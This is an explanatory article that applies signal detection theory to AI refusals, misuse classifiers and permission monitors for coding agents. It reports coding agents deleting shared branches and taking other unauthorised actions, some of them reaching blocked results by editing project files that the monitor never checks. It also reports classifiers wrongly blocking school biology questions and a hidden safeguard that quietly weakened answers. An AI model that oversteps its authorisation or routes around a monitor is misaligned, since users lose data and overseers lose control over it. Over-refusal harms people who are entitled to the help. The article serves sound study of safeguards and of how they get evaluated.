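Anthropic reported that, in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A lower cut-off would produce that pattern, although d′ may have risen too. Claude Opus 5 is a better candidate for a real improvement in detection, because Anthropic found that it kept a high rate of harmless responses with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

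At such extreme rates, it is hard to tell a good model from a better one. A commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, called the harmful-request test saturated when that model reached 99.78%. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic added harder tests for both harmful and benign requests. False-alarm rates can be just as imprecise. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* (2025) gave Opus 4.1 an over-refusal rate of 0.08%, give or take 0.09 points, so the true rate could have been close to zero or about twice the reported figure.

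### Does the theory fit language models?

Splitting refusals into d′ and c is useful only if the two can move separately in a language model. Stating a base rate in the prompt is a good test, because the theory predicts that this should shift only the criterion, c. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six small open-weight models, before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant, on whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The prompts gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. The higher figure moved c towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both base rates. Across all 72, c moved by 1.19 on average, while d′ moved by 0.14 in no consistent direction, so the theory held approximately.

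However, the models adjusted by the wrong amount. Raising the probability that a text is by an AI from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, so an ideal observer would raise the logarithm of the odds by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Before assistant training, the models raised it by only 0.18 to 1.40. After assistant training, five of the six raised it too much, by 3.67 to 10.93. If refusals work the same way, a system prompt that warns of frequent attacks could make a model far more inclined to refuse than the warning justifies.

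Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, can change more than the criterion. When Cacioli raised it from 0.1 to 2.0 in 168,000 trials with three small models, the criterion moved, but the area under the ROC curve also grew by 0.07 to 0.15. The models had not become more knowledgeable. One of them got 59% of trivia questions right at the lowest temperature and 34% at the highest. Temperature changes the answers whose correctness the model has to detect, whereas in an experiment on human vision, the picture stays the same when the observer becomes more cautious.

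Cacioli's models were also far from equal variance, with ROC slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 instead of 1. In studies of human memory, the slope is about 0.8. Gupta and Tanwisuth's "answer" prompts have a d′ of 2.46 and a c of 0.553. If the slope for refusals were 0.6 and c fell to 0.302 along the same curve, the usual formula would give a d′ of 2.33. Sensitivity would not have changed, and d′ would appear to fall only because the formula assumes equal variance. This error could explain some of the small differences between prompt families, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large for it to explain.

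More fundamentally, models may not weigh evidence by degree at all. Dong and colleagues built a test called FlipAct from 1,880 questions about everyday situations, such as whether a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room. A fixed rule scores each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brings the room to normal, and the right answer is yes whenever the score is above zero. Because these scores give the strength of the evidence, they could fit a curve to how often a model answers yes at each score. The curve's slope measures sensitivity, and the criterion is the score at which the model answers yes half the time.

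The yes-rate jumped between scores of −1 and 0 and was flat on either side, whereas signal detection theory predicts a steady rise. Models approved of actions that made no improvement about as often as they approved of helpful ones, and no model was reliably more likely to say yes at +3 than at +1. This resembles the pattern predicted by the rival threshold theory, in which an observer either detects something or doesn't. If refusals followed the same pattern, a model would be no more likely to refuse a request for a weapon of mass destruction than a request that barely crossed the threshold. However, FlipAct concerns household tools, and its scale is coarse.

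*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and then received each request in a fresh conversation, for a total of 3,754 data points. The signal was the model's own refusal, whether or not the request was dangerous. Overall d′ was between 2.4 and 3.5, but it fell to between 0.5 and 2.1 on borderline requests, which a model refused only some of the time. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because behaviour that changes with a paraphrase is hard to predict. Still, d′ from a test full of obvious cases is a poor guide to d′ on doubtful ones.

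In Gondil's tests, Llama 3.1 405B had a high d′ of 3.29 but a strong bias towards predicting refusal, with a c of −0.86. These values imply that it correctly predicted 99% of its refusals but also predicted refusal for 22% of the requests it went on to answer. GPT-5.2 had a lower d′ of 2.40 but a more balanced criterion, and its predictions were right more often (89% against 80%).

### What does improve discriminability?

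Dong and colleagues used different kinds of training to change the criterion and sensitivity. They first pushed four models towards acting by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity, then trained each model to imitate its own altered copy. This moved the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. The shift carried over from FlipAct to six other benchmarks, where balanced accuracy rose if the model had been too reluctant to act and mostly fell or stayed level if it had been too willing. Training on the correct answers instead raised sensitivity in all four models, and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but only on FlipAct. Training on shuffled answers changed the results on the other benchmarks as much as training on correct answers did.

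Laubrock found a similar limit. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training made it better at recognising AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But on short chat messages, it tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. Features that suggest AI authorship in news may suggest human authorship in chats. Training a model on labelled dangerous requests may likewise improve its d′ on requests of that type but help little with new types.

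A prompt can also help if it contains information and not just an instruction to be careful. When Laubrock put 16 labelled examples before each chat message, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 cases, but two examples made hardly any difference.

A model may also detect a difference that its answers don't reflect. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity, which separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance, and some were clearly below it, which no choice of criterion can cause. Gupta and Tanwisuth similarly note that their d′ describes refusal behaviour and doesn't directly measure whether a model recognises harm. A low d′ may therefore mean that the model fails to detect the danger, or that it detects the danger and answers anyway.

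### Answers between refusing and complying

Many good responses to doubtful requests are neither refusals nor full answers, and OpenAI changed its training to allow for them when it released GPT-5 in 2025. Its earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. "Safe-completion" training grades the response instead of the request. It penalises harmful content, more heavily when the harm is more serious, and otherwise rewards helpfulness. A model can then explain in general terms how a disease spreads and leave out the laboratory steps. OpenAI argued that a yes-or-no decision works badly when the same question could come from a researcher or an attacker.

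A model trained this way can score worse on a test that counts only refusals as alarms, because the test treats harmless general advice in reply to an unsafe request as a miss.

Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted about 2.4 million responses into six types: compliance, refusal, a clarifying question, safe help, following higher-ranking instructions, and treating quoted text as data. About a third of all responses were clarifying questions, and only about a sixth were refusals. Prompts that encouraged questions raised the share of questions from 32% to 47%, and prompts that encouraged safe help raised the share of safe help from 2.8% to 6.8%. Only refusals counted as alarms, so d′ under the "clarify" prompts may be rather low (2.28) partly because models responded with questions to some harmful requests they would otherwise have refused.

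The definition of a refusal can reverse the ranking of two models. Gondil counted partial refusals, such as declining one thing and offering another, as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy in predicting its own behaviour fell from 89% to 57%, while Llama's stayed at 80% because Llama seldom gave partial refusals.

Partial answers can also hide misses. In RefusalBench, nine of 18 frontier models often helped with dual-use prompts but added caveats and left things out. Weidener and colleagues therefore graded responses on five levels, from full compliance to no usable response. Whether a partial answer is a sensible compromise or gives away dangerous information depends on what it leaves out, and a count of refusals doesn't measure that.

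Signal detection theory still applies to these cases if "alarm" means withholding the dangerous content, however the model does it. Anthropic's rate of harmless responses and Al Hasan and Biswas's rate of harmful answers both count responses this way. But harm is harder to judge than refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade every response, and their grades gave similar over-refusal rates but substantially different rates of harmful answers. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, a human checker agreed with the automatic labels on 72 of 105 responses, and most of the disagreements were about what counted as safe help.

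## How do companies set the thresholds of misuse classifiers?

A misuse classifier is a program, separate from the chatbot, that checks requests and answers and can block an answer. It produces a score, and its developer can set the cut-off directly, which isn't possible with a model's own refusals.

A model's over-refusal rate is a poor guide to how often its users get turned away, because the model and the classifiers around it can block requests at very different rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes tests with the classifiers switched off. Without a system prompt, the model refused none of the benign requests, which touched on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas. Yet Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that the released model's classifiers block some harmless work on computer security.

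Anthropic has published the most detail about its design, called Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what to allow, such as help with college chemistry homework, and what to block, such as help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic generates example conversations from the rules and trains the classifier on them. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

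### A cut-off fixed by a false-alarm limit

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In most of their experiments, they set the cut-off much as Neyman and Pearson proposed. They ran each classifier on WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, and chose the cut-off at which it flagged 0.1% of them before measuring how often attackers got through. They don't derive the 0.1% from any estimate of the harm a miss would do. They say the older system's refusal rate and computing cost had made it hard to deploy, so the limit probably reflects what is practical for a commercial product.

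One version works in two stages. A small model checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger model, which can block them. The team in effect limited the small model's misses, by setting its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks recorded in earlier tests. At that threshold, it passed on about 10% of traffic. The larger model kept the usual 0.1% limit on flags.

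The production version replaces the small model with a probe on the chatbot's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal. The final score combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's. On recorded attacks, these two scores were less correlated than the scores of two ordinary classifiers, and two-stage screening depends on that kind of independence.

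OpenAI also screens in two stages, but its first filter sorts by topic. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI described a fast classifier for GPT-5 that determines only whether content relates to biology, whereas their own first stage looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. A topic filter sends every biology student's question to the second stage, which then has to separate nearly all of the dangerous content from the safe. Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1 start similarly, with a probe that escalates anything that appears related to cybersecurity.

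The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is a drop of 87%, and Anthropic presents it as the gain from the new design. The comparison isn't like for like. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design and calibrated it to 0.1% on WildChat, it flagged only 0.073% of production traffic:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Flag rate in production | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
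|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, small model first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, probe first (production) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production system flags about a third less than the rebuilt version, so much of the 87% must come from something other than the new design, such as a different cut-off or different traffic. The clearest gain from the new design is in cost.

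All of these are flag rates, meaning the share of all traffic that the system flags, harmful requests included. Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, which would make it a false-alarm rate. With p for the base rate, the two are related by

flag rate = pH + (1 − p)FA

For any classifier better than chance, the flag rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, so mistaking the first for the second makes the system look slightly worse than it is. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of requests and catches every harmful one. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, hits account for 0.001 percentage points of the flag rate, and the two rates are nearly equal. If one in 5,000 is harmful, hits account for 0.02 points, and the false-alarm rate is only 0.03%. Changes in the flag rate over time are harder to interpret, because a fall could mean fewer false alarms, fewer attackers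 or more misses.

A limit on the average rate across all conversations also allows much higher rates for some people. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, calibrated to the same 0.1% on WildChat, flagged more benign scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers did.

### Estimating the misses

Nobody can count the misses in production, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated them by offering outside red-teamers up to $35,000 to get past the classifiers. The red-teamers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them that each scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of details.

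One success in 198,000 queries doesn't mean that the classifier catches 99.9995% of dangerous requests, because most of the queries came from people still looking for a method, and someone who has found one can reuse it. The improvement over the rebuilt 2025 system could also be due to chance. At that system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Bounty programmes also miss some methods. Experts outside the programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the version with the small model first, but nobody in the programme did.

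A test on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges gives a figure closer to a hit rate. With the cut-off set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. If 1.4% were the miss rate and 0.1% the false-alarm rate, d′ would be about 5.3, though real attackers would adapt to the probe, which the recorded attacks don't reflect.

Those figures also show that a fixed limit on false alarms implies a different trade-off as a classifier improves. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a 0.1% limit implies that a miss is as bad as 850 false alarms when the classifier's d′ is 3, and as bad as about 9,400 when it is 5.3. A developer that keeps the limit at 0.1% through several generations of classifier is implicitly treating a miss as worse each time, even if nobody there has changed their mind about the danger.

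### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Its earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough for such a capable model, so it routed most biology and chemistry requests, as well as flagged cybersecurity requests, to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. It gave a small group of vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted.

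Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and expected many false alarms. It judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In effect, Anthropic limited misses first and accepted whatever false-alarm rate followed.

Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of queries above, because a session contains many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with a 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of sessions would include a fallback. The figure also averages in programmers and novelists who never mention biology, so the rate among biologists could be higher.

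*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June, gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that the classifier was more likely to block school biology than virology, but the results suggest that it worked more or less as a topic filter.

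*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, run before the safeguards changed. Fable 5 refused 17% of questions from a medical licensing exam, 20% of questions about research abstracts, and 99.4% of requests to diagnose a rare disease from a list of symptoms. It was right on 96.6% of the licensing questions it answered, but the refusals lowered its overall score on the exam to 79.7%, the lowest of four models. Some blocks looked arbitrary. One group of rare-disease cases included three patients with Marfan syndrome, and the system answered two and blocked the third.

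None of the 1,945 refused questions in that study went to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had advertised the fallback. Okonkwo and colleagues concluded that the mechanism wasn't operating. The likely reason is that switching is automatic in Anthropic's apps but API customers have to set it up themselves, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

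Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard. When a request concerned the development of frontier language models, such as the infrastructure for training them, the system weakened Fable's answer without switching models or notifying the user. Its methods included altering the prompt. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and objected to the hidden filter because it misled users. Critics similarly told Fortune (2026) that a tool should do what its user asks or tell them that it won't. In a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic had estimated that the hidden filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those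 organisations send no more traffic than average, the filter would affect roughly 30% or more of their requests.

Anthropic apologised within two days and made these interventions visible fallbacks like the others. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be aimed more narrowly and cause very few false alarms.

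The theory supports that reasoning. Someone who sees every flag can learn roughly where the cut-off lies and stay just below it, so a visible safeguard needs a lower cut-off, which causes more false alarms. OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails* reported that Anthropic accepted the additional false alarms. But the reasoning is incomplete, because a hidden false alarm does more harm than a visible one. The user may unknowingly rely on a bad answer and can't report the mistake, so the developer loses one way to find out how common false alarms are.

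### Widening the margin

On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, because much weaker models could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often.

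According to the same post, Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that it believes are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which in signal detection terms means it chose a lower criterion.

Anthropic's second reason for a wide margin is that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway, so not every miss is equally bad. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale that grades jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. One factor is how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to a famous software flaw in 2021, before anyone knew of it, would rank as serious, but the same jailbreak would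 score 0 today because every scanner detects that flaw.

### What did the August retraining change?

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had retrained the biology classifier and that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its tests. It said everyday questions about symptoms or lab results would now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

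An 85% cut in fallbacks could come from a higher cut-off, from better discrimination or from both. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the launch classifier flagged 90% of benign biology requests and 99.9% of dangerous ones, and that nearly all biology requests are benign. An 85% cut brings the false-alarm rate down to 13.5%:

| Invented biology classifier | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
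| At launch | 90% | 99.9% | 1.8 |
| Higher cut-off only | 13.5% | 76% | 1.8 |
| Better discrimination only | 13.5% | 99.9% | 4.2 |

Users would notice the same improvement in both cases. In the second row, though, the classifier misses 24% of dangerous requests instead of 0.1%.

Anthropic's account describes both a shift in the threshold and better discrimination. Its diagram shows the boundary moving to let more benign requests through, and the company says the classifier has become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. Discrimination probably did improve somewhat, because the launch classifier was so crude that there was a lot of room for improvement, and the company wrote new training data with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, which it wouldn't have needed just to move the threshold.

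Anthropic also rewrote the constitution, which defines the signal the classifier should detect. This is different from moving the cut-off or improving discrimination. At launch the target was close to "anything about biology", so blocking the giraffe question was a hit. If the new rules remove school biology from the target, fallbacks become less frequent even if the classifier is no better at recognising a dangerous request. The definition also affects what Anthropic counts as an error. A chemist designing a drug still gets a weaker model, but Anthropic doesn't count this as a false positive because it means to block such dual-use requests.

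Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it doesn't give a miss rate. It could settle most of the question by running the old and new classifiers on the same dangerous requests, including disguised ones, and publishing both hit rates. Without those rates, outsiders can't rule out something like the second row of the table. Anthropic's own checks would presumably have caught a loss that large, but a rise in the miss rate from 0.1% to 1% would be much easier to overlook.

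The evidence is better for cybersecurity, where Anthropic loosened the safeguards with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* described the 60% as a cut in false positives. These are different measures, because the new rules allow Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some of the interventions that disappeared may have been correct under the old rules.

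This time Anthropic also published results on misses. Fable 5.1's classifiers got top marks on a test set of harmful requests, and an automated attacker with 400 attempts per task did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The security company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use. Having no successes on the 100 harmful questions is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%. Even so, better discrimination would produce this pattern of fewer blocks on defensive work and about the same resistance to attack.

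Fable 5.1 still has a wider safety margin than Opus 5, which Anthropic attributes to Fable 5.1's greater ability in cybersecurity. Under the cost rule, a more capable model should have a wider margin, because a miss by its classifier does more harm.

### Why a fallback justifies more false alarms

Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. If so, each false alarm does less harm, so the best threshold is lower.

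In the earlier chatbot example, where a miss was as bad as 10,000 wrongful refusals, the best cut-off caught 77% of harmful requests and flagged 1.2% of safe ones. If getting a weaker model's answer is a tenth as bad as getting none, a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms. β then falls from 10 to 1, and the best cut-off catches 93% of harmful requests and flags 6.7% of safe ones.

More than five times as many innocent users trigger the classifier, but the total harm to them falls, because the 668,000 fallbacks do as much harm as about 67,000 refusals and there were 117,000 refusals before. Misses also fall, from 23 a day to seven. A developer that adds a fallback without changing the cut-off gets only part of this benefit.

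How much performance a fallback loses depends on the task. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that on harmless reasoning problems, Opus 4.8 alone scored 0.74, while Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback scored 0.92, level with the best models in the study. Even with the fallback, 4% of calls returned nothing, mostly because the fallback also refused. On the rare-disease cases, where Fable 5 refused almost everything, Opus 4.8's top diagnosis was right 27% of the time, so a fallback would have been much more useful than a refusal.

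Some fallbacks affect more than one answer. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the text that triggered the classifier may then trigger it again. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. The right baseline for judging a fallback also changes over time. On launch day, a biologist sent to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than the day before. By September, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models was telling Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

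Unlike a refusal, a fallback still gives an attacker whatever the weaker model will provide. The cost of a miss in the formula for β should therefore be only the extra harm that the stronger model makes possible. If the weaker model would do a tenth of the harm, β rises by only about 11%. If it would do nine-tenths, β rises tenfold, which cancels the whole advantage of less harmful false alarms. When Anthropic made Opus 5 the fallback for biology, innocent users got better answers, but so did users the classifier had correctly flagged, unless Opus 5's own safeguards stopped them.

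## How well do monitors of AI agents work, and do human reviewers do better?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a programmer's computer, some of which are hard to reverse, such as deleting files or publishing code. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each risky command. In "auto mode", a language model makes that decision instead and can block a command before it runs. By November 2026, auto mode was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Because the user and the model make the same decision, signal detection theory can compare them as detectors.

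The signal is a harmful action the user hasn't authorised, so the same command can be fine in one session and a serious mistake in another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the code. The agent deleted branches from the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

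### How auto mode decides

The classifier doesn't check most actions. Claude Code always allows the agent to read and search files, and to edit files inside the project, because programmers can review and reverse those edits. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and anything the agent sends over the internet. It first runs a quick check that outputs only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If this check flags an action, the classifier processes the same material again and writes out its reasoning before deciding.

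Both checks receive the user's messages and the agent's commands. They don't receive the agent's explanations, because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad idea. They also don't receive the output of its commands, because a file or web page could contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic added the explanations and outputs, the classifier became worse at catching unauthorised actions. Without the user's messages, the classifier had the fewest misses of any combination Anthropic tried, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

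Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out:

| Version | False alarms (10,000 actions) | Misses (52 real cases) | Misses (1,000 artificial cases) | d′ (real cases) | c (real cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 2.9 | −0.1 |
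| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% | 3.6 | 0.85 |

The reasoning step makes the system much less likely to block, and it also seems to improve discrimination. With a d′ of 2.9, Anthropic's quick check alone would have missed about 41% of the unauthorised actions if its cut-off had been raised to give 0.4% false alarms, compared with 17% when the reasoning step was included.

The 17% comes from only nine misses in 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and d′ anywhere from about 3.2 to 4.0. Even 30% is well below 41%, so the improvement in discrimination is probably real. The 52 cases may also be easier to catch than average, because they came from sessions in which an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it later. They therefore exclude any unauthorised action that nobody noticed.

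A false alarm does little harm. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task, and Claude Code brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The expected-cost rule therefore favours a low cut-off, but a c of 0.85 is fairly high, corresponding to a β of about 21. If one checked action in 1,000 were unauthorised and harmful (an invented figure), that β would be right if a miss were as bad as 47 false alarms. Losing a company's database seems much worse than 47 retries. Anthropic says it has tried to reduce the misses by rewriting the classifier's instructions but hasn't found a change whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

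### Would people have caught more?

Anthropic first wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, then tested how carefully people review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor paid to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

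The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode let through, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943. If their errors were independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, rather than six, so those commands were probably harder for people too.

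Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for either detector in this trial. Hit rates alone don't show how well a detector tells dangerous commands from safe ones, because one that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. Claude Code users reject 3% of ordinary permission prompts, which can serve as a rough false-alarm rate for people. Combined with their hit rate of 13.6%, it gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.5. On these figures, people are much worse than the monitor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and much less ready to object.

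The 13.6% hit rate comes from testers in an artificial environment, while the 3% rejection rate comes from users working on their own projects. Some of the prompts those users rejected were presumably dangerous, and others were harmless but not what the user wanted. Anthropic's earlier article put rejections at 7%, which would lower d′ to about 0.4. But no realistic false-alarm rate would raise d′ to 3.6. With a hit rate of 13.6%, people would have to reject only about one harmless prompt in a million.

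Two experiments in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* showed that d′, calculated with the usual equal-variance assumption, came out misleadingly low when screeners were more willing to report a threat. Anthropic's human reviewers were very reluctant to object, so the same error would make them look better than they are.

Urging people to be more careful would mostly move their criterion. With a d′ of 0.8, people who caught 65% of dangerous commands would also reject about 35% of harmless ones, which few programmers would tolerate.

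The trial may still underestimate how well users judge when they have something to lose, because the testers had no stake in the code. Anthropic was also evaluating a product that it was about to make the default. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Their low rejection rate for individual prompts may have as much to do with the stream of small, similar prompts as with their ability to judge. Many users had also already avoided the prompts by giving standing permission for whole classes of commands.

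Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. This agrees with the trial, but users choose their own mode. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, so the manual sessions may have included more work on live systems, where the same mistake does more damage.

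Another of Anthropic's figures is not evidence that its classifier is useful, because false alarms alone could explain it. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, and Anthropic takes this to mean that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

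### When the request leaves the limits unsaid

An independent test gave a far worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs: cleaning up branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The user's aim was always clear, but the requests were deliberately vague about which items the agent could touch or how much was at risk. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts for the resulting 253 actions, which match the error rates that Ji and colleagues report:

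| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | 27 (hits) | 115 (misses) |
| Authorised action | 22 (false alarms) | 89 (correct rejections) |

Auto mode blocked 19% of the unauthorised actions and 20% of the authorised ones. This gives a d′ of −0.03, which is no better than blocking one action in five at random.

The classifier did poorly partly because many actions bypassed it. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a project file, which auto mode allows without a check. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and the published rates imply that 51 of them were unauthorised. But the classifier did no better on the 160 actions it checked, blocking 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones.

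Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different cases. In signal detection terms, the humps for safe and dangerous actions overlapped more in Ji and colleagues' test. Anthropic took its safe cases from everyday traffic, and most everyday commands look nothing like an attempt to wipe a server. In Ji and colleagues' test, a safe action and a dangerous one could both delete a branch and differ only in whose branch it was. If the request doesn't say whose branches the agent may delete, the two humps lie on top of each other, and no cut-off can separate them.

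Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this explanation directly. They ran the same 128 tasks on later versions of Claude Code and two rival agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each with its own permission checker. The three agents took 143 unauthorised actions, and 132 of those broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

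| Product | Misses, limits unstated | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, limits unstated | False alarms, limits stated | d′, unstated | d′, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% | −0.2 | 3.5 |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% | −0.1 | 2.5–2.7 |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% | −0.3 | 2.9 |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, which moving a cut-off can't do. With the limits stated, Claude Code's d′ was about the same as in Anthropic's own test. The figures are imprecise, because Claude Code had only 24 unauthorised actions, and its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them on three passes over the same requests. The added sentences also came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be.

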